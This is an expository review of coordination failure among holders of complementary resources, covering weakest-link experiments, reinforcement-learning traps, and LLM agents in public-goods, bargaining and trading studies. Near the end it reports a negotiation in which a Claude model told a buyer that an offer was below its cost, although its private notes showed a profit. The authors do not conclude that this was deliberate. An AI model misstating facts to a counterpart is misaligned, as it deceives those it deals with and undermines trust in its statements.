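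Their players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player received 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest number and paid 10 cents for every unit of their own, so the benefit was twice the cost, as in the running example. Each player also received a fixed 60 cents, which kept earnings above zero. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Each group played ten rounds, and after each round the experimenters announced only the lowest number.

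Players' first choices varied widely, but from the fourth round on, the lowest choice in each of the seven groups was 1. By the tenth round, 72% of players were choosing 1.

The experimenters then set the cost of effort to zero for some of the groups. Players could no longer lose money by choosing a high number, and 84% of them chose 7 immediately, rising to 96% by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, choices fell again, and 84% of the players were choosing 1 within five rounds. The zero-cost rounds are good evidence that people understood the payoffs and wanted the higher outcome, so the most likely explanation for the low choices is that players doubted the others would choose high numbers.

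The group could abandon 7 quickly even though nearly everyone had just chosen it. If each of 14 other players chooses 7 with probability 0.96, all of them do so only 56% of the time. That is barely above the 50% needed to make 7 a better bet than 1, and the return of the cost gave everyone a reason to lower their estimate of the chance that all the others would choose 7.

The result troubled theorists because the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium could not explain it. Crawford (1991) pointed out in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that those refinements mostly test whether an agent would stick to an equilibrium it already expects, and every level passes that test here. To choose 7, a player has to think that its merits are obvious, that the others find them obvious, and that the others expect everyone else to find them obvious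 too. Crawford added that learning to anticipate the collapse doesn't prevent it and may even reinforce it.

He also described a companion experiment in which payoffs depended on the *median*, the middle choice when all are put in order. Groups of nine almost always settled at the median they started with, and they did not fall to the lowest choice. One low choice can't drag down the median of nine people. But Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note in *When and Why?*, their survey of coordination failure in the laboratory, that the penalties for being out of line also differed between the two experiments. The minimum rule may therefore not explain the whole contrast.

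### Pairs, threes and larger groups

The collapse is much less common in small groups. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) collected results from several experiments with the same seven levels and compared the lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
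| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The row for three people is the closest human evidence for the running example. After five rounds, fewer than a fifth of those groups were at the top and more than a third were at the bottom. The drop from two players to three is steeper than one would expect from the confidence calculation alone.

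Pairs have another advantage, which may explain some of that drop. In a fixed pair, a player who chose 7 and sees a minimum of 4 knows the partner chose 4. The player can lead by example by staying at 7 for a round or two, and the partner can safely follow. Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran pairs that changed partners every round, so a player who led by example would not benefit from it later. Choices in those pairs showed no clear trend, but in fixed pairs 90% of the players reached 7 within seven rounds.

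In his own experiment, Weber tested whether a small group's success would last as the group grew. Each group had 12 students. In five groups all 12 played from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in every one. In nine others only two students played at first, and the rest joined on a schedule that everyone knew, nearly always one at a time, having seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. All nine starting pairs reached a lowest choice of 6 or 7. Three of these groups kept it at 7 as they grew to 12, and two more kept it at 3 or above for at least two rounds with all 12 playing. In three others it had fallen to 1 by the time all 12 had joined.

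In three more groups, the newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing about the earlier rounds. These groups also started well as pairs, but all three were down to 1 by the time they had eight members. Slow growth worked only when the newcomers had watched the group succeed and the others knew they had.

Holders of three different resources can't copy this method directly. Two of Weber's students could earn the full amount on their own, but the holders of food and power can't make any bundles without water, so they would have no success to show the third holder.

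They could start with small quantities instead. Supplying 1 unit takes as much confidence as supplying 10, because the possible gain and the possible loss shrink together. But a failed trial loses 1 unit instead of 10, and a few successes would give everyone reason to be more confident. An experiment that Devetag and Ortmann describe gives this idea some support. Participants could choose among 101 levels instead of seven, and their small exploratory moves tended to be upwards. The experiment also ran for twice as many rounds, so the finer steps may not fully explain the result.

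Devetag and Ortmann concluded from the whole literature that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The remedies they list fit the confidence calculation well. People aim higher when the best outcome pays more and when effort costs less. The effect of cost is particularly informative because, as long as the cost stays above zero and below the benefit, changing it doesn't change the equilibria. It changes only how sure an agent needs to be that the others will supply.

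Their conclusion is harder to apply to groups without these advantages. The same survey lists several replications of the original collapse in groups of 6 to 14 people, which differ from the successful groups mainly in lacking whatever aid the experimenters were testing. Failure may well be rare among holders that can talk, move in small steps and see what everyone did, but it looks close to normal for a large group that must commit without any of this.

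Playing more rounds is less certain to help. Devetag and Ortmann report that Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl Ehrhart got better results in 1998 by letting groups play for longer, though not every group reached the best outcome. Berninghaus and Ehrhart also reduced the payoff per round as they added rounds, so the players may have been bolder because each mistake cost them less. Later experiments have not consistently found a benefit from longer play.

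Letting players choose their partners has a much larger effect. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) used the same payoffs as Van Huyck and his colleagues and had fixed groups play for 30 rounds. Of eight ordinary groups of eight people, three reached a minimum of 7 for part of the game and four fell quickly towards 1. In ten other groups, each player also chose whom to interact with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. Nine of these groups reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. Groups of 24 with the same freedom also reached a minimum of 7.

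Exclusion explains the improvement. When a player had chosen the lowest level among someone's partners, that person cut the link in the next round 38.5% of the time. Most excluded players then chose a higher level and asked to come back. Players had an incentive to exclude, because a player at 7 who kept one partner at 1 earned 10 points, while one who dropped that partner and kept six others at 7 earned 111. By the end, players rarely excluded anyone.

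Exclusion doesn't work when each holder is the only supplier of a resource. The food and power holders can't drop the water holder and keep six sevenths of their former income, because without water they have no income. Exclusion would work if the settlement had a second well. Riedl and colleagues' result is therefore more informative about the value of having a substitute supplier than about how three indispensable holders could discipline one another.

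### How trial and error leads to the same trap

Learning agents can get stuck at a low level without forming any beliefs about one another. Crawford worked through a version of the game with the running example's payoffs but only two levels, 1 and 2. If everyone chooses 2, each player earns 2. If one player then drops to 1, that player earns 1, and the players still at 2 earn nothing. The player who dropped earns less than before but more than anyone else, so in a group whose members copy the highest earner, everyone soon drops to 1.

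When the same players meet in random pairs, a few low choosers do limited harm, and the population moves toward everyone choosing 2 if more than half start there. When they all play together in one large group, one low choice is enough to make the others start choosing lower. This matches the difference between small and large groups in laboratory experiments, although Crawford did not claim that people actually evolve or imitate in this way.

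*Reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earned more, has a similar difficulty. At the start of training, the agents usually act roughly at random. Suppose the food holder is learning while the other two each supply a random whole number of units from 0 to 10. Both supply at least k units with probability ((11 − k)/11)². The food holder's kth unit is worth 2 · ((11 − k)/11)² on average and costs 1. The third unit is worth 1.06 and the fourth 0.81, so the food holder earns the most by supplying 3.

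| Units the food holder supplies | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | −3.64 |

The water and power holders learn from the same figures, so all three move towards 3. Once there, a holder that tries 4 spends more on supply and gets nothing in return. If they stop experimenting, each goes on earning 3 per round when it could earn 10. Supplying 10 looked like the worst choice during training because the others had not yet learned to supply that much.

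Supplying is harder to learn and sustain in larger groups. A learner does best to supply 5 when it has one partner that supplies at random, but nothing when it has nine. Experimenting can also stop holders from supplying fully once they all do. If ten holders supply 10 but each tries a random level one round in ten, all nine of a holder's partners supply 10 only 42% of the time, so the holder would do better to cut its own supply to 8. Three holders experimenting at the same rate could stay at 10.

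Researchers call this error *relative overgeneralisation*. A learner settles on an action that does fairly well with many of its partner's actions and passes over one that would do best if the partner chose the matching action. The standard example is the climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff the table gives for their pair of choices.

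| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both choose A. But with a partner that acts at random, A averages −6.3 for either agent, while C averages 1.7 for the first agent and 3.7 for the second. Both therefore start with C and receive 5. The first agent can then raise the result to 6 by switching to B, and the second can raise it to 7 by also switching to B. They can't improve further one agent at a time, because if either tries A alone, both receive −30. The penalty for a mismatch has the same effect here as wasted supply has for the holders.

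Later algorithms address the problem by making the learner more optimistic. In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht trained each agent to assume that the others would choose whatever was best for that agent. This assumption is reasonable in what they call no-conflict games, where all agents have the same favourite outcome. The running example is a no-conflict game, because no holder can earn more than the 10 it gets when all three supply fully. Christianos et al. reported that their method found the best equilibrium in a range of small games.

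Optimistic learning works when all the holders use it. An optimistic food holder paired with a cautious water holder from another developer will supply 10 and lose 10 every round until its training lets it notice the loss. Optimistic methods are therefore more promising for agents that train as a team than for agents with different owners.

### Language models with a minimum and with a threshold

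Language-model agents start with habits from their training, and in games like this one those habits often favour contributing. Of three recent studies, only Kumar and colleagues' includes a game with a strict minimum, a weakest-link game with the running example's payoffs but ten players. The study tested 41 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from families such as Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Granite, OLMo and Phi.

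Near-best play in 64% of cases is far above what large groups of people manage. But Kumar and colleagues ran their simulations model by model, which suggests that all ten holders were copies of a single model. Copies tend to choose alike, so the result is probably less remarkable than it would be for ten independent holders, who would need 93% confidence in one another. If one copy's reasoning leads it to choose 10, the others' reasoning probably does too, and the confidence needed is then closer to 50% than to 93%. Groups that mix models from several developers would be a harder test.

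Across all six games in the study, larger models came closer to the best outcome for the group, but a tenfold increase in size brought them only about 0.05 closer on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompting the agents to think about what the others were thinking also helped a little, while prompting them to reason step by step made no difference. Group size had no clear effect, unlike in the experiments with people, but Kumar and colleagues caution that they varied it over a narrow range.

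The same models also worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports under a shared budget. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game produced somewhat more accurate but less complete and lower-quality reports. So high effort in the game isn't a general measure of how well a model works in a team. In a game where the best outcome is also an equilibrium, choosing 10 shows optimism about the other players and involves no sacrifice if they choose 10 too.

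In the second study, *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026), a group has to invest a threshold amount in a project before it yields any return, so early contributors don't know whether the rest will contribute enough to reach it. The experiments compared two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. Qwen, which the study treats as the better reasoner, tended to free-ride, and its groups stagnated, while Llama's groups passed the threshold and reached the profitable stage. Outside incentives could fail during the early, resource-poor phase. Mixed groups escaped the deadlock more often, and specific numerical commitments helped far more than slogans did.

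The study attributes Qwen's failure to its rationality, but two models are too few to support that, especially since they come from different companies and differ in many ways besides reasoning ability. Kumar and colleagues tested many more models and found that versions built to reason at length were on average no further from the best outcome than the others. Withholding also isn't always the more rational choice in such a game. If the others will contribute enough for the project to succeed with one agent's help, contributing can be the selfish choice for that agent too.

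Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested more recent models in a different threshold game. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units.

For any p below 1, contributing nothing is an equilibrium. Reaching the target is also an equilibrium when p is at least one half. At p = 0.9, players who all give their fair share keep 20 each, while players who all give nothing keep 4 on average. When the risk is high, the group is therefore in much the same position as the three holders. There is one good equilibrium and one bad one, and which one they reach depends only on what they expect each other to do.

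The threshold is more forgiving than a minimum, though. Three players who give everything can reach 120 without any help from the other three.

The study tested five models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five gave roughly a fair share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. Several models could correctly pick the plan with the higher average payoff at different levels of risk, but still contributed about the same amount. When the instructions stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

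A fixed habit of giving one's share is a simple solution to strategic uncertainty. Three holders that always supply 10 get their ten bundles, even if none of them has worked out why. But the habit wastes resources when a partner doesn't share it. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted partners that gave nothing, so the target was out of reach and every contribution was wasted. None of the models consistently made the best response, which was to give nothing too. In the food, water and power game, an agent that kept contributing in this way would deliver food to a settlement that had no water.

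Mixed groups were fragile for a related reason. When players had each given exactly their fair share, one partner stopping in the last round often left the pool just short and put everyone's savings at risk. Groups that had given more than their share could absorb the shortfall, but giving extra offers no such protection under a minimum rule.

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In their game, as in the holders' game, whoever contributes least in a group earns the most in that group, except that everyone ends with nothing if the target is missed and the catastrophe is certain. In a population of six agents, all playing together, copying favoured the model that gave the least, and the group met its target less often. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, copying favoured the model that gave exactly its fair share when the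 risk was moderate or high. In the larger population, an agent's earnings also depend on how often its groups succeed, so a low contributor loses some of its advantage by making its own groups more likely to fail. A developer that ranks agents only against their own groupmates could therefore select the ones that cause shortages.

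## Trade and bargaining between agents that hold different resources

So far the holders have only chosen how much to supply. If they can also exchange resources, a holder that would lose by supplying can ask for something in return, and two holders that swap goods on the spot don't have to trust each other's promises. But trade has its own difficulties, several of which are worse when the resources are complements.

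To see what the holders would have to settle, suppose that bundles are now private, so that whoever puts one together uses it alone. Each holder starts with 10 units of its own resource, supplying them costs nothing, and nobody can make a bundle without trading. A holder that sells its stock at price pᵢ and spends the proceeds on bundles can afford

10 · pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

of them. Added over the three holders, this comes to 10 whatever the prices are, which is exactly what the stocks can make. Supply and demand therefore balance at any prices, and the prices decide only who gets how many bundles. At equal prices each holder gets 3.3. If food costs twice as much as water or power, the food holder gets 5 and the other two get 2.5 each. Nothing in supply and demand favours one division over another, so the holders have to bargain.

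A slight shortage changes this completely. Suppose the water holder brings only 9 units. As long as food or power has a positive price, the holders together want more than 9 units of water and fewer than 10 units each of food and power. The price of water therefore rises relative to the other two until food and power are worth nothing, and the water holder gets all 9 bundles. Pouring away one unit raises its share from 3.3 bundles to 9. In the original game, where all three holders benefited from every bundle, the same cut would have left it worse off. Real food and power holders would hardly give their stocks away, so this isn't a forecast. Still, market prices can give a holder a reason to create a shortage even when supplying is free.

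### Barter in a circle

Barter is difficult when no two agents want each other's resources. Suppose that, besides its own resource, the food holder needs only water, the water holder needs only power, and the power holder needs only food. The food holder would like to swap food for water, but the water holder has no use for food. The other two pairs have the same problem. Economists say these traders lack a *double coincidence of wants*, a phrase that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons.

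The three agents could trade in a circle, with food going to the power holder, power to the water holder and water to the food holder. All three gain if each one delivers. But if the water holder takes the power and keeps its water, the food holder gets nothing in return for its food. The food holder can't retaliate by withholding food from the water holder, because the water holder doesn't want any.

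Alternatively, the water holder could accept food it doesn't want and trade it to the power holder for power. Food then serves as money. This takes only two ordinary swaps, but the water holder has to be confident that the power holder will accept the food, and the food must not spoil before then. Power would make poor money because it is expensive to store.

In the running example, every agent needs all three resources, so any two agents want what the other has, but a single swap doesn't give either of them all three. After the food and water holders trade, both still lack power, and the power holder can bargain with each of them knowing that their food and water are useless without it.

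Trade between pairs also allows a coordination failure like the one at zero supply. Riane (2026), in *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu*, models traders who each name the quantities they want to sell to and buy from every other trader. The amount that changes hands is the smaller of what one side offers and the other requests. Having no trade at all is always an equilibrium, because an offer that nobody has requested achieves nothing. Riane proves that equilibria with trade also exist whenever the economy contains a circle of trades with gains to be made. That proof assumes everyone starts with a little of every good, so it doesn't cover agents who each hold a single resource. The no-trade result doesn't depend on this assumption.

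### Prices that never settle

Prices could in principle replace this matching. When a resource is scarce, its price rises and people want less of it, until demand matches supply. Herbert Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) showed that this adjustment can fail for three traders arranged in the circle just described.

Trader 1 owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. Trader 2 owns one unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and trader 3 owns one unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Each trader treats the two goods they want as perfect complements.

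Selling its unit brings trader 1 an income of p₁. One unit of each good it wants costs p₁ + p₂, so it can afford p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of each. Trader 3 can afford p₃/(p₁ + p₃) of good 1, and trader 2 doesn't want any. Since there is one unit of good 1, the *excess demand* for it, the amount by which demand exceeds supply, is

z₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) + p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − 1 = p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

Shifting every subscript forward by one gives z₂, and doing so again gives z₃. When the prices are equal, all three are zero and each trader sells half of its unit and buys half a unit of the other good it wants. Scarf notes that no other relative prices balance supply and demand.

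Now let each price change at a rate equal to its own excess demand. Two quantities then stay constant. One is the sum of the squared prices, which changes at the rate 2(p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃). Every trader spends exactly what it earns, so the total value of what they want to buy equals the total value of what they have to sell, and the expression in brackets is zero. The other is the product of the prices, which changes at the rate

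p₂p₃z₁ + p₁p₃z₂ + p₁p₂z₃

Substituting the excess demands and collecting terms with the same denominator turns this into

p₃(p₁ − p₂) + p₁(p₂ − p₃) + p₂(p₃ − p₁) = 0

In units where the squared prices add up to 3, the balancing prices are 1, 1 and 1, with a product of 1. Any other prices whose squares add up to 3 have a smaller product. Since the product can't change, prices that start anywhere else circle the balancing prices forever, without reaching them or getting steadily closer.

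To see why the circling happens, suppose food is good 1, water is good 2 and power is good 3. Food starts at a high price of 1.4, and the other two start at 0.72.

| Good | Price | Amount wanted (one unit exists) | What happens to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.40 | 1.00 | Stays put for the moment |
| Water | 0.72 | 1.16 | Rises |
| Power | 0.72 | 0.84 | Falls |

When food is expensive, the food holder becomes rich and spends part of its income on water, which drives up the price of water. The water holder then becomes rich and drives up the price of power, and the power holder drives up the price of food. Because this cycle repeats, the holders never trade if they wait until all their plans to buy and sell are compatible.

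This instability needs at least three goods, because Scarf reports that prices always settle when there are only two. Prices also settle when all goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one makes people want more of the others. The instability therefore requires complements, but it also requires traders who want different things. If all three holders want the same bundle, as in the running example, prices need not cycle. Scarf's first example is extreme, since each trader owns only one good and can't substitute at all, but he also built milder examples with the same instability and judged it to be relatively common.

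Real traders don't wait for someone to announce balancing prices. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004) tested the prediction in a laboratory *double auction*, where buyers and sellers post offers and trades go through as soon as a bid meets an asking price. From one trading period to the next, average prices converged where the theory predicted convergence, and circled in the predicted direction where it predicted circling. Within a single period, prices showed only a weak tendency to follow the predicted path.

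Trades do happen in such a market, but at prices that leave some possible gains unrealised. *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium* makes this point about the 2004 experiment and examines whether a different market mechanism could stabilise the prices. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same balancing prices can be unstable under one method of adjusting prices and stable under another, which suggests that a different mechanism could help. So the holders' difficulty comes from the trading procedure as well as from their wants.

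The holders could avoid the search by calculating the balancing prices in advance, which is easy for three goods but may not be for large numbers of goods. Bruno Codenotti, Amin Saberi, Kasturi Varadarajan and Yinyu Ye studied economies in which each trader brings one distinct good and wants goods in fixed proportions. In 2006 they proved that finding balancing prices in these economies is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in any two-player game, and no known method always finds one quickly.

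### Deals that private information blocks

Two traders can miss a worthwhile deal even when they only have to agree on the price of one good. Suppose a food holder wants to buy a unit of water. Providing it would cost the water holder between 0 and 100, and the food holder values it at between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely. Each knows only its own figure. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

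A seller that asks for more than its cost gets a better price if the deal goes through, but is more likely to lose the deal. The buyer has the same reason to bid less than the water is worth. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 25 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 8.3. A seller with a cost of 30 therefore asks for 45, and a buyer who values the water at 50 bids 41.7. They don't trade, although a deal would have created a gain of 20.

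Trade takes place only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, which blocks 44% of the deals worth making. These are the least valuable deals, so the traders still realise 84% of the possible gains.

Better rules can't remove this loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when the range of possible costs overlaps with the range of possible values, no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade while also leaving both sides willing to take part, giving neither a reason to misreport, and balancing its own budget (as summarized in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*). The result depends on the overlap, because if everyone knew that the water cost less than 40 and was worth more than 60, a fixed price of 50 would always work.

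The loss grows when more holders have to agree. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, the chance of completing a deal that needs everyone's consent falls towards zero as the number of people increases, even if the deal is almost certainly worthwhile.

For example, a buyer might need one unit from each of several holders. Supplying it costs a holder either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and only that holder knows which. The complete set is worth 0.75 per holder to the buyer. With many holders, the average cost is close to 0.5, so the set is nearly always worth buying. But a holder whose cost is 0 can claim that it is 1, and in a large group this carries little risk because one claim hardly ever decides whether the buyer can afford the set. If the buyer pays every holder 1, the total exceeds what the set is worth. The only way to discourage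 exaggeration is to call off many worthwhile deals.

| Holders who must agree | How often the deal is worth making | How often it can go through, under the best possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 20 | 98% | 31% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 10% |

Two holders lose nothing here, and three lose only the least valuable deals. In Cournot's model, separate owners set their prices too high even though they know exactly what they are selling and to whom. Privately known costs are a further obstacle because they block deals even under the best possible pricing rules.

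### Discovering that trade is possible

All of this theory assumes that the holders know how to trade. Crockett, Smith and Wilson tested this with people in 2009. Their participants each produced two goods on a computer screen, and nobody told them that they could exchange them. Some discovered exchange and then specialised in the good they produced best, but others remained largely self-sufficient and earned less.

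Reinforcement learners start with much less knowledge, and don't even know that the other agents have goals. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains why they might never find out. An exchange is a sequence of actions by two agents that gives no reward until both have finished, so they have to complete it by chance before they can learn its value. Suppose two agents each pick at random from nine actions, and a swap requires each to put something down, step across and pick something up. A single agent does these three things in order once in 729 attempts, and both do them at the same time about once in 531,000. Rewarding each agent for its own curiosity, a common remedy, doesn't help much because one agent's curiosity is unconnected to the other's.

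The study's environment, Fruit Market, made trade easier to discover by including trade offers among the available actions. Some agents are better at growing apples and others at growing bananas, and each may prefer the fruit it grows badly. An agent could broadcast one of a fixed set of offers, and the software carried out the exchange when another agent's offer was compatible. With these built-in offers, the agents learned to specialise and trade. When the experimenters changed supply or demand, prices mostly moved as textbook economics predicts. When apples and bananas grew in different regions, some agents became merchants who bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive. But when agents could only drop fruit for others to pick up, they learned not to give any away.

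In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) trained four agents that learned to exchange food just by dropping it and picking it up. The agents gathered fruit and greens, which grew at opposite ends of a grid. The foods were near-perfect complements, since an agent earned 1 for eating both in the same time step but only 0.1 for eating one kind. Agents were heavily penalized for being in the dark away from a campfire, so they spent each night close together with nothing else to do.

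After about 10,000 rounds of training, the agents had learned to forage by day and return to the fire by night. For another 45,000 rounds they sat by the fire without exchanging anything, although each could have earned far more by sharing. Then they began to swap: an agent put down half a unit, stepped onto its partner's square to collect what the partner had put down, and went back to repeat the exchange. By the end, each pair was exchanging about 1.5 units a night out of an ideal 2.5. When the experimenters weakened the pressure to gather at the fire, reciprocal exchange didn't develop.

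The half-unit swaps kept the possible loss small, which probably helped. Agents learned not to let their partners cheat them, but a third agent sometimes took the food. All four agents could gather either kind of food, so one that never discovered trading could still earn something. That makes the experiment somewhat easier than the problem where each agent controls one resource.

### What language-model traders know about one another

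Language-model agents don't have to discover trade, because their training text contains many examples of it. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents bargain over real belongings for about seventy of its employees, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. The main questions about such agents are how much of the possible gains from trade they achieve and what prevents them from achieving the rest.

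*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on a market with two agents and two resources. Each agent had several units of one resource and one unit of the other, and valued the one it had less of more highly. The agents could see each other's stocks, send up to eight messages, and trade any whole number of units. The experimenters varied what each agent knew about the other's preferences: nothing, which resource it preferred, or the exact value it put on a unit of each.

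Exact values helped some models and hurt others, as these shares of the maximum possible gains show.

| Model (both agents) | Knows which resource the other prefers | Knows the other's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The weaker results in the middle column improved because the agents found better trades. Where results were stronger, the agents had few better trades left to find and used the extra information to bargain for a larger share.

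Hard bargaining can reduce the total gain from trade, as an example based on the study's setup shows. Agent A has 3 units of food and 1 of water, and values each unit of food at 45 and each unit of water at 55. Agent B has 1 unit of food and 3 of water, and values each unit of food at 95 and each unit of water at 5. If A trades its 3 units of food for B's 3 units of water, A gains 30 and B gains 270, for a total of 300. If A instead offers only 1 unit of food for the 3 units of water, A gains 120 and B gains 80. B may accept because it is still better off than without a trade, but the total falls to 200. If A knows B's exact values, it can calculate how little food it can offer while still leaving B better off.

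The loss occurs because the agents have no money. With money, they could exchange everything and B could pay A compensation. Without it, A can get a larger share only by keeping food that B needs more. Resource holders who can compensate each other only with food, water and power are in the same position.

Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the two agents' combined gain. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 per negotiation when it knew only the other agent's preferences and 1.50 when it knew the exact values. As a share of the maximum, the second agent's gains rose by 11.1 percentage points and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

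Exact values became more useful with more resources. Ten resources allow far more possible exchanges than two, and the obvious exchange, in which each agent hands over everything it has more of, realises only 43% to 72% of the maximum. With ten resources, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings, including GPT-5.1, whose share rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. GPT-6 Sol did about equally well with both. Conversation could partly make up for missing information about the other agent's preferences. When the experimenters raised the limit from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points when it started out knowing nothing about those preferences, but only 2.8 when it knew the exact values.

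In the mediated version, a third copy of the model proposed a trade to maximise total gains, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. The mediator made better use of exact values than the traders did, and with them the results across four models came close to the maximum. With less information, the agents did better by negotiating directly, since they could learn from each other's replies and the mediator couldn't. The mediator also had a different goal and instructions from the traders, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from where the information was held alone.

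The same study included bargaining over the price of a single good, where any agreement captures all the gains. With a limit of four messages, two copies of GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 70% of negotiations when they knew only whether a profitable price existed, and in 93.3% when they knew each other's exact figures. But the average equality score of their agreements, where an even split scores 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about the score of a 94 to 6 split. With a limit of six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100% and its equality score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The agent that made the first offer usually got most of the gain.

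One negotiation seems to illustrate Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the good at 26.6, but each knew only its own figure. The buyer offered 25. The seller calculated in its private notes that this would earn it 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer concluded that the cost must be above 25 and made a final offer of 26, which the seller also rejected, so neither gained anything. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the case doesn't establish an intent to deceive.

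In the third setting, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time and couldn't revise it. Exact information reduced the gains more here than in the other settings. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains when given only the ranking of the traders' costs and values, but 64.1% when given the exact amounts. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With exact amounts, sellers in every model set prices further above their costs, and buyers in nearly every model bid further below their values, so many bids no longer reached the asking prices.

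Agents with exact information know whether a deal is worthwhile, but they must still agree on a price, so this does not contradict the theorem. If a seller's cost is 20 and a buyer's value is 80, and both know it, any price between 20 and 80 is an equilibrium. With only one chance to name a price, they may easily choose incompatible ones and again fail to coordinate, this time over how to divide the gains.

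Unlike in the holders' game, agents in these markets added up the values of their resources, so food was worth something without water, and an agent that failed to make a deal kept a useful stock. Among holders of perfect complements, a failed deal leaves both sides with nothing useful, which should make agreement more attractive but also makes failure more harmful. All ten models also ran at a low reasoning setting, so the shares may understate what they could achieve.

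### Bargaining measured against a benchmark

The resources in a supply chain are closer to complements, since a supplier's goods and a shop's customers earn little without each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies 9,840 negotiations between a seller that can produce an item for 30 and a buyer that can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 items or about 40. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. A buyer that expects high demand may want to hide this to negotiate a lower payment.

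Liang and Xu compared nine models with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each side makes its best choice given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly after every offer. The prompts gave the agents all the figures they needed, but not the equilibrium strategy. In the main experiment, two copies of the same model negotiated with each other.

| | Agreements reached | Rounds needed | Share of possible gains | Share after charging for delay | Loss-making contracts accepted |
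|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Equilibrium benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |

The high agreement rate is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Both sides knew from the start that a profitable contract existed, since 60 is more than 30, and only the buyer had private information. In equilibrium, the two sides always reach agreement under these conditions.

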